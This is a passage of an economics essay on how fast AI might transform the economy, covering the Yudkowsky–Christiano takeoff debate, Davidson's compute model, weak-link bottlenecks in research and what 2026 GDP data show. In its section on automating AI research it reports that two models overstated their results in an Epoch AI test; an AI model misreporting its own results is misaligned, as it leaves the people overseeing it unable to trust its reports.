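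Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, but the same brains can also do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Fairly few genetic changes separate us from our ape ancestors, so a small change in design can make many kinds of work possible at once. Chimpanzees share most of our design, but they don't build even crude rockets. By the same reasoning, an AI with 95 percent of the right design might add little to the economy, and its successor might be able to do almost everything.

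Christiano discussed this comparison in 2018 and thought it misleading. Evolution never selected apes for their ability to run an economy, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product of something else. AI developers do select for usefulness, since they test for it, sell it and work on whatever customers complain about. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to improve steadily, and a slightly worse AI to transform the economy before the best one arrived.

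Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might differ from apes but not why its progress should be smooth. Developers can want usefulness to rise steadily and still find that the next workable design is far better than the last. He accepted that models such as GPT-3 had a strange kind of generality, covering many subjects without much depth, and that this made AI somewhat more like Christiano's picture. But he expected developers to find something deeper before the shallow kind had got past regulators and spread through the economy.

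### From 20 percent of cognitive work to all of it

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimates how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks.

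Davidson chose 20 percent because a single success such as driving could account for 5 percent, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world GDP of $100 trillion, because about half of GDP goes to labour and 20 percent of that half is $10 trillion.

Davidson then estimates how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI for all the tasks than for 20 percent of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, although he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation, rising investment increases effective compute about threefold a year, and the gap takes eight years to cross. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives five years. When Davidson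 runs that model many times with different assumptions, the median is about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His personal range is wider, from about four months to 20 years, also with a median of three.

Barak's reasoning is different but leads to a similar answer. He assumes that the share of tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so half as many tasks take at least two hours as take at least one. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the share of tasks that people still have to do. Reducing that share from 80 percent to 1 percent takes just over six doublings. This would take a little over three years if the horizon doubles every six months, as Barak assumes, and under two years at the tenfold annual growth from early 2026.

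Barak calls his assumption extremely aggressive, and notes that machines have taken over tasks at a slow and steady rate for the past 80 years. In the freelance projects, longer tasks weren't harder for AI, which is another problem for the assumption. If the last tasks left to automate are physical or need a human presence, a longer time horizon in programming won't enable AI to do them. Davidson's model has a related weakness, because it attributes progress mainly to more computing power and better software, and leaves out the data AI might need from the real world.

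A three-year gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do 100 percent would be hard to reconcile with Christiano's forecast, even though AI's abilities would rise step by step. His test requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one. Davidson's estimate of the gap leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it, so firms might have only begun to reorganise around the 20 percent when AI reached 100.

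### What has happened since 2021

AI's path so far looks more like the one Christiano described. OpenAI's models improved on GDPval at a roughly steady rate, the time horizon METR measures has lengthened with each generation of models, and companies have sold broad but unreliable AI for several years. Yudkowsky was right that one design could cover many fields, since nobody had to build a separate system for each of GDPval's 44 occupations. But the first versions did poorly in those fields, and later ones have improved over several releases.

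Individual abilities still improve in jumps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 22 to 65 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and from 0.19 to 0.84 on a measure of reading sheet music. But on Artificial Analysis' general index, which averages several tests, Astra gained only 0.3 points, from 60.9 to 61.2. AI can become capable in one field quite suddenly while the average barely changes, because it doesn't become capable in every field at the same time.

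None of this rules out the larger jump Yudkowsky expected, since that was supposed to come from AI more general than any yet built. The economic boom that Christiano expected before AGI hasn't clearly begun. People still use AI in only about one in ten of the cases where it could help. This slow spread of useful but unreliable systems is close to what Yudkowsky predicted for this stage.

It is also hard to say whether AI has reached Davidson's 20 percent threshold. GDPval suggests that AI passed it some time ago, at least for desk work with a clear brief. Fable 5's 15.8 percent on freelance projects is just short of it. Claude's 22 percent of working time in cognitive jobs is above it, but includes a lot of work that people still do with its help. If AI reached the threshold in 2026, Davidson's median puts the automation of all cognitive work in about 2029. His personal range also allows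 2027 or 2046, which covers both a sudden arrival and a long boom.

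## New products, industries and discoveries

Davidson's 20 percent threshold is based on the tasks of 2020, so it excludes anything people began to do later. The cost-share formula likewise assigns no value to an ability that nobody had before.

A new ability can become worth money in two ways. It can improve a task people already pay for, as AlphaFold may improve the choice of drugs. The formula then applies to the drug research, not to the prediction itself. Somebody can also use the ability to make a product that people couldn't buy before.

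Most such products would be too small to notice in GDP. Suppose AI reads household contracts for $2 each, when a lawyer would charge $300. If all of America's roughly 130 million households had ten contracts a year read this way, they would spend $2.6 billion, or 0.008 percent of GDP. Not all of that would be extra output, because households would spend less on something else. The service might be worth $20 a contract to them, but its total value would still be less than 0.1 percent of GDP. A new product changes GDP noticeably only if people spend a lot on it, as they came to do with cars and air travel.

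### Can something new reduce output?

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the economy grows because people invent new varieties of goods. The production function from the weak-link model shows why variety can help. If an economy spreads a fixed amount of resources X equally over N equally important varieties, its output is:

Y = X × N^(1/(σ−1))

Suppose σ is 3, so the varieties can replace one another fairly easily. The exponent is then 0.5, and doubling the number of varieties raises output by 41 percent without any extra work or machines. Output rises because people get more value from the same total quantity when it is spread over more varieties.

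If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, so doubling N cuts output by three quarters. Every item on the list is then an essential task. In the journey comparison, the journey has twice as many legs, and each leg takes twice as long because it has half as many workers.

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, so they don't let the list of tasks grow. Instead, they allow new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so an invention can never make the economy poorer.

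This works well for tractors but less well for heart transplants, which didn't replace an older way of doing the same thing. Jones and Tonetti also tried adding a layer of new products on top of the tasks. This made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions, and they left it for future research.

The fall in output at low σ is a property of the equation and should not be expected in practice, because a firm adds a step to its work only if the step improves the product or the law requires it. Both models probably apply, at different levels. New products add to what people can choose from, while the steps needed to make each one are weak links. AI could therefore make a thousand new products possible, but a shortage of electricians could limit production of all of them.

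Jones and Tonetti count new products as part of baseline growth, which they estimate was slightly negative. That would mean new products added nothing on balance, apart from what came through better machines. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's guesses about past automation, so it can't establish how much new products contributed.

### Jobs that didn't exist in 1940

Employment records suggest that new kinds of work matter a lot. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that had appeared since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

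The estimate comes from an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the occupations people write on their forms. The Bureau adds a title when enough people report it. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but the index did not include "Airplane designer" until 1950. The Bureau added fingernail technicians in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018.

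A new job title doesn't always mean a new activity. The Bureau added "Sommelier" in 2010, long after people began recommending wine in restaurants. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that new titles often reflect a new specialty within existing work, or a niche that has grown.

They also had to guess how many people held each title. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they assumed that 5 percent of its workers held them. New titles probably start with fewer workers than old ones, so this method likely gives too high a figure.

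Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) avoid the guess in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* by reading what individual workers wrote on their forms. The Stone Center's 2026 summary of the paper, published under the same title, reports that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The older estimate was 60 percent since 1940. If new work had appeared at a steady rate, that would imply about 43 percent since 1970, so the older estimate may be more than double the true share.

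Even 18 percent is a lot of new work, and it seems valuable. Workers in new jobs earn more than similar workers in old ones, and the pay gap is four times as large when technology created the job. The gap shrinks as more people learn the skills.

The 2023 paper also matched the text of patents to occupations to find where new jobs come from. New job titles appeared where inventions, such as a better way to strengthen fingernails, improved or extended what an occupation produces, but not where inventions did the workers' tasks for them. If AI follows this pattern, doing existing work more cheaply will create little new work.

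These records count only people, which is a large limitation for AI. An activity that AI ran by itself would never add a title to the index.

Forecasts of AI's effect also tend to leave out new activities. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes two ways technology raises productivity, by making old tasks cheaper and by creating new ones. But its estimate that AI will add 3 to 9 percent a year to growth comes from a model of work that people hand over to AI agents.

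### A sector that doubles every year

A new activity can grow quickly for years before it has a noticeable effect on GDP. Suppose a sector run mostly by AI makes up 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $96 billion a year in the United States. Suppose also that it doubles every year and that everything it produces is extra output.

| Year | Sector's size, as a share of today's GDP | Points added to growth |
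|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6% to 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2% to 2.4% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4% to 4.8% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.8% to 9.6% | 4.8 |

In the first two years, the extra growth would be hard to tell from the economy's usual ups and downs. In the fifth year, it would more than triple normal US growth, and the sector would end that year almost as large as manufacturing. The starting size hardly matters, because a sector one tenth as big would reach the same point a little over three years later.

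The calculation holds only if the doubling continues, and falling prices are one of several things that could stop it. If the price of a given piece of AI work halves each year, customers have to buy four times as much each year for their spending to double. After five years they would have to be buying about a thousand times as much, and they would need to find uses for it all.

A sector can also run out of customers. Dourado's example is the media, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP. A sector that starts at 0.3 percent and doubles every year would pass that size in under three years. Dourado adds that writing is easy and editing is hard. When content is unlimited, he wants only "works of staggering genius", and he doubted that a language model could produce them. To reach 10 percent of GDP, an AI sector would have to sell far more than entertainment.

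Energy is another possible limit. If each dollar of output kept needing as much computing and electricity as it does now, doubling output five times would take 32 times as much of both. More efficient software could make up for this. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that AI software becomes three to four times as efficient each year. But the computing power that AI companies use for experiments has grown just as fast, so better software hasn't reduced the demand for chips.

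Growth in AI investment may also slow. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI has grown quickly partly because investors have rapidly increased their spending, which gets harder once they are already spending hundreds of billions. But the same reply says that if companies put half of what AI produces back into AI research, progress could speed up when AI does as much work as millions of people, long before it does as much as billions.

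A response on LessWrong to *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* argues that the semiconductor industry could still grow a lot even if productivity stagnates in all the big industries Dourado lists. Growth would then depend more on how fast people build computers than on how fast the population grows. This is possible, but it requires enough demand for what the computers produce.

### How far can AI speed up research?

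Research is the main candidate for turning a new ability into lasting growth, because one discovery can improve many industries at once. But research also consists of tasks, and some of them are hard to speed up. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link model to it. (He is an economist at Northwestern University and a different person from Charles Jones of Stanford.)

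Benjamin Jones asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress if it divides its money between people and machines in the best way. The answer depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He usually assumes bottlenecks equivalent to σ = 0.5. The arithmetic is then the same as in the weak-link formula when freed resources move to other tasks, except that it gives the speed of progress instead of the level of output.

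About two thirds of research spending goes to researchers' pay, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and materials. If everything in that other third became limitless and free, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, or (1 ÷ ⅔)². But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a centrifuge. If it could replace only half of that third, unlimited AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

AI achieves much more when it takes over some of the researchers' own work. The table again assumes that the amount of work machines do, including laboratory equipment, becomes unlimited.

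| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks, however productive it is at them. Machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now if AI took over 60 percent of the tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it took over 80 percent.

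There is some evidence for σ = 0.5 in research, but it is indirect. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated how the quality of a team's work depended on its members. Their estimate of σ for the median field was about 0.5. But AI may make up for slow experiments more or less easily than a strong scientist makes up for a weak colleague.

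*AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, gives a simpler argument. A computer can run a statistical analysis in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and economists spend much of their time on such analyses. Yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since statistical software arrived, although, according to the talk, nobody has a good measure of this.

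Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) make a milder assumption in *AI in Science*. They divide research into four stages (finding a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. Taken literally, this means a tenfold gain in design makes science ten times as productive even if testing doesn't improve at all. With σ = 0.5 and four stages of equal cost, the gain would be at most 1.8 times. The choice between multiplying and averaging therefore matters more than most details about what AI can do.

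### From faster research to faster growth

Faster research in some fields may not speed up the whole economy by much, because industries with slow productivity growth act as a second set of weak links. Benjamin Jones calls this the "double bottleneck". Suppose AI-driven research makes productivity grow by 10 percent a year in industries that account for half of spending, while it grows by 1 percent in the rest. Overall growth starts at 5.5 percent. But the fast industries' products keep getting cheaper, so with σ at 0.5 their share of spending shrinks. Growth falls to about 3.6 percent after 20 years and 1.9 percent after 50.

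Smaller improvements could still be worth a great deal. If AI made productivity grow 1.44 times as fast, growth would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today, instead of about 15 times.

That comparison holds only if the acceleration lasts, and it might not, according to Benjamin Jones's own model. He cites evidence that further progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so a single improvement in AI would speed up growth more at first than later. Growth would stay at 2.6 percent only if AI kept taking over research tasks.

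EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation even if AI supplies many more of them. Some of the benefit of new ideas may also come in forms other than output. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research could give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which might matter more to them than faster growth.

### What AI discovered in 2026

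Benjamin Jones predicted in 2025 that AI could enormously speed up progress in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Two results in mathematics have since supported his prediction. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released that month.

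The Navier–Stokes and Unique Games results are great discoveries with very little direct market value. The $1 million prize for solving the Navier–Stokes problem was about the only monetary value anyone had put on it. Engineers already use approximations to calculate how air flows over a wing, and the proof doesn't help them design a better one. The Unique Games result implies that for many problems, no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. This may save programmers from looking for better ones, but it doesn't give them a new product to sell.

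A more recent AI solution is more relevant to business. Sophie Huiberts describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). It is a new algorithm for linear programming, a method that airlines and factories use to plan schedules and production. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. But existing programs already solve most practical cases quickly, so the new algorithm will save money only if it is faster in practice, which the proof doesn't show.

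Oettl (2026) points out in the slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can go through all four stages of software research thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas new drugs and chips need physical tests. Mathematics doesn't need physical tests either. Discoveries should therefore come fastest in fields where testing is digital, which aren't necessarily the fields where a discovery is worth the most.

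### Can AI speed up its own development?

AI research could be the exception, because it is mostly digital and its results have obvious market value. If AI found better ways to train AI, each generation could help build the next.

AI already does part of the work of developing new AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work on Claude. Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach but can't yet design its own successor without human help.

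AI in 2026 seems much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test covers only one method, and a model that fails to match one good human idea might still find others.

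Better ideas might not be enough. According to Inference Magazine, AI companies have less trouble finding researchers than finding enough computing power for experiments. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who thought that the Gemini team would work about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. Copies of an AI researcher also need computing power, so if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a company should run no copies and use the chips for experiments.

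Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion using the elasticity of substitution (σ). If AI progress needed only researchers, it thinks a runaway loop of software improvement would be about as likely as not. But if researchers and experiments are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in manufacturing, where one estimate of σ is 0.7, the loop would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI says there is no good estimate of σ for AI research itself. If it were 1 or more, this limit would disappear.

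### Is automating research worth more than automating everything else?

Epoch AI expects most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, while the leaders of several AI companies expect science to be its greatest contribution. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Epoch AI attributes about 0.4 percentage points of this to research and development, half of it private and half public. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods.

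The economy also contains far more ordinary work than research. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent more labour throughout the economy raises output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more research raises it by a little over 1 percent. It expects the larger economy to bring more investment and more learning by doing, which would accelerate growth without much help from research laboratories.

Epoch AI considers the objection that these figures underestimate the effect of research, because a discovery benefits many firms that didn't pay for it. It replies that even if research caused all TFP growth, published estimates would still imply that research is only half as powerful as labour.

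But the 0.4 points probably understate what research contributed. Companies bought computers because somebody had invented them, so part of the growth from extra equipment also depended on research. Epoch AI's estimate of research's share rises from one fifth to one half when growth from extra equipment is left out and only TFP growth is counted. Benjamin Jones gives the example of travelling from Illinois to California, which took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes less than five hours by plane, an improvement that extra wagons could not have produced.

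Epoch AI's numbers also imply that an extra dollar's worth of research would produce roughly four times as much as an extra dollar's worth of ordinary work. Epoch AI says Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. So 1 percent more labour of all kinds costs 20 times as much as 1 percent more research labour, but produces only about five times as much. The true ratio is probably lower than four, because research also needs equipment. Even if Epoch AI is right that ordinary work will account for most of AI's value, the first capable AI workers could still do more good in research.

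Epoch AI also argues that research requires a wide range of skills. It reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research.

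Events so far only partly fit Epoch AI's prediction. AI does far more of the work at AI companies than in the rest of the economy, but these companies are unusual because their researchers work on computers and know the tools better than anyone. Medical research is a better test because it involves handling tissue samples and toxic materials, and AI is far from automating it.

Companies will also tend to buy AI for ordinary work, even where research would do more for the economy, because they keep a larger share of the gain. A company that automates its accounts keeps most of the saving, at least until its competitors do the same, while a company that makes a discovery usually earns only a small part of what the discovery is worth to everyone else.

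## What GDP figures show so far and what they miss

If companies were already gaining a lot from AI, Americans should be producing more per hour of work than past growth would suggest. The latest figures look strong at first. Real (inflation-adjusted) GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at a rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

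An annual rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, which it rarely does. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows GDP growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by about 2.2 percent. That is fairly ordinary, since GDP grew by a little over 3 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s and by about 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2019.

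The figures also change as more data arrive. The first estimates for the third quarter were 3.4 percent for GDP growth and 3.6 percent for productivity growth. For the second quarter, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its figure for GDP growth from 1.5 percent in the second estimate to 2.2 percent in the third. An upward revision of 0.9 points in the annual rate, like the one for the third quarter, raises that quarter's output by about 0.2 percent. That is as large as the whole gain from using AI that the cost-share formula gives for mid-2026, so a gain of that size would be impossible to see in one quarter's data.

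Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the 12 years before. That is close to the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI, and that AI's own effect has been small so far. The recent rate is also barely above the average since 1947, whereas growth from 2007 to 2019 was unusually slow.

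In a March 2026 update to his *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that newly revised figures showed signs of gains from AI that earlier figures had not shown.

Comparing industries is a better test of AI's effect than comparing periods, because AI should help some industries long before others. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted US industries into three groups by how much of their work AI can affect. Productivity grew fastest in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady, whereas a gain from AI should have widened the gap between them. They add that even a wider gap could have other causes.

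Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. This might be a sign of automation, because machines taking over tasks would lower that share. But the share had been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main reason.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP because companies spend money building it or because people produce more with it. So far the spending is much easier to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The boom is already bigger than the one in telephone and fibre networks in the late 1990s.

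Most of that money doesn't add to American GDP, because it pays for equipment made abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $80 million of it on imported servers and $20 million on local construction. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $80 million for imports, so GDP rises by $20 million.

The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI spending boom had added to GDP. He counted only the spending above its earlier trend, an excess that reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports. In the model, this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent since mid-2024. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent, or less than 0.3 percentage points of growth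 a year.

The economy also had few idle workers when the boom began, so some of the new activity displaced other activity. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the extra spending, and the higher rates discourage housebuilding. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP, and spending on new factories dropped by 22 percent in a year. These declines are consistent with displacement, though Furman doesn't attribute all of them to AI.

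Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers and chips took about as much away from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In Furman's data, the extra spending took more than two years to reach 1.3 percent of GDP. Even without subtracting imports, it would have added only about 0.6 points a year to growth, so Slok must be counting more kinds of spending or a shorter period.

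Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Slok also finds "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies. Investment in AI can still raise GDP before it pays off, just as building a railway employs people long before the first train runs. But investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spent $840 billion on data centres every year from now on, that spending would support the level of GDP but add nothing to its growth. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

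Nobody has directly measured how much the whole economy gains from using AI. Furman thinks there are small signs of higher productivity "if you squint", but he leaves them out of his 0.6 percent. The best available figure is probably still the 0.2 percent from the cost-share formula, which depends on a rough judgement about how often people use AI.

Company executives think the gains are larger. Those surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported positive effects on productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The cost-share formula leaves out new products, so 0.2 percent could be too low. But a firm that wins customers from a competitor will report higher demand even if total output hasn't changed.

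### AI revenue is still small beside GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The two companies had hardly any revenue four years earlier, but $100 billion is only 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of their customers are abroad.

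Revenue also isn't the same as a contribution to GDP. When an accounting firm pays $1 million for AI, GDP includes only the accounts the firm sells, just as it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. If the firm produces the same accounts at the same price, its loss offsets the AI company's gain. GDP rises only if the firm produces more or frees workers who then produce something elsewhere.

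In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the GDP of the whole AI sector. They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory is on one island, which imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. They count training new models as investment. The island's GDP in 2025 comes to about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions, such as an even split of computing power between training models and running them.

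### When prices fall faster than revenue grows

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States grew 2.4-fold in 2025, while the amount of work that models did for users, adjusted for quality, grew about 39-fold.

The difference comes from prices. Each month, Korinek and McKelvey recorded the price of processing a given amount of text with the cheapest model at each level of test performance. This price fell by 97 percent a year. Models' answers also grew about 2.2 times as long, so the cost of an answer fell by slightly less, 94 percent, and a dollar bought 16 times as much. Multiplying 2.4 by 16 gives roughly 39.

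Suppose a company spends $1,000 a year on AI summaries of its contracts. If the price falls by 94 percent and the company orders 16 times as many summaries, the AI provider's revenue stays about the same. Revenue alone would not show the increase in summaries.

Whether GDP should be higher depends on what the extra summaries are worth. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is that real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in quality had passed straight into final goods. They don't believe anything like this happened. They accept that test scores are an uncertain guide to usefulness, and they don't claim that measurement errors are large enough today to change the headline figures much. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) similarly objects that users may care about more speed and power only up to a point,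 as when a company with 500 contracts gains nothing from a 501st summary.

Most AI is used to make other products, so undercounting it distorts GDP less than it first seems to. If cheaper summaries let the company sell more of its own product, GDP already includes that output, even if statisticians credit it to the wrong industry. The error is more serious where people buy AI directly, or where the final product is hard to measure. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to halve its prices and does the same amount of work, its output can appear to shrink.

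The spending figures also bear on the weak-link argument. When computers became cheaper, their share of income eventually fell. AI became far cheaper too, but spending on it more than doubled each year, which suggests that people kept finding new tasks for it. This is limited evidence that AI is useful across many tasks, because around half of the computing power went to research and training, which companies fund in the hope of later demand.

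Earlier worries of this kind, about computer chips and the internet, mostly came to little. Economists who looked for missing output found some, but too little to explain slow growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could turn out differently because earlier technologies helped people work, so a shortage of people's time limited the gains. If AI can do the work alone, buyers will compare its price with a wage instead of with last year's model. The price might then stop falling so fast, and growth that was invisible in revenue could appear in GDP quite suddenly. (Korinek also works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this research in other posts.)

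### Benefits that nobody pays for

Many people use AI chatbots for free. GDP includes the electricity and equipment that companies buy to run the chatbots, but not the benefit to users. If 100 million Americans would each be willing to pay $20 a month to keep a free chatbot, the uncounted benefit is $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of GDP. At $100 a month, it would be about 0.4 percent.

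Free AI can lower GDP. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an adviser $300 may be better off, but measured spending falls by $300 until they spend the money on something else.

These uncounted benefits matter less when we compare growth today with growth in the past, because GDP has always left out a lot. Antibiotics cost a few dollars and save lives, and web searches have been free for decades. Growth figures understate AI's effect on living standards only if uncounted benefits are rising faster now than they used to. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists other things that current statistics handle badly, including AI services bought across borders and changes in how businesses work.

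### The productivity J-curve

A business that reorganises around AI has to write new procedures, train staff and find out what works. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts mostly don't record it as one. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this omission makes measured productivity first fall below its true level and later rise above it, in a J-shaped curve.

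An example firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop producing goods and work on reorganising the firm. In year 3 the other 90 become 5 percent more productive. In year 4 the ten return to producing goods, and all 100 workers are 15 percent more productive than at the start. The last column values the reorganisation at $1 million a year, the output the ten workers gave up.

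| Year | Measured output | Change | Output including reorganisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | – | $10.0 million | – |
| 2 | $9.0 million | −10% | $10.0 million | 0% |
| 3 | $9.45 million | +5% | $10.45 million | +4.5% |
| 4 | $11.5 million | +22% | $11.5 million | +10% |

In year 2 the firm seems to be doing badly, though its workers are as busy as ever. In year 4 productivity seems to rise by 22 percent, more than twice the true improvement. TFP figures would stay too high for some time afterward, because statisticians would count the extra output but not the $2 million investment that helps produce it.

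Productivity gains from computers took 15 years to appear in the data, according to Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). If AI's gains took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release, they would appear in 2037.

The J-curve may well explain disappointing results at individual firms, but it probably isn't hiding a national boom. A firm that moves ten workers to reorganisation has lower measured output for as long as they stay there, but its growth suffers only in the year it moves them. For the J-curve to take half a point off national productivity growth every year for five years, firms would have to move an extra 0.5 percent of all working hours into reorganisation each year. By the fifth year, the equivalent of about four million Americans would be working on it full time, which seems far too many when surveys suggest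 that AI use is still shallow. Measured productivity has also grown at a normal rate, with no visible dip.

### How the 2021 forecasts have done

Five years is long enough to check some of what Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shulman expected.

| Subject | View in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
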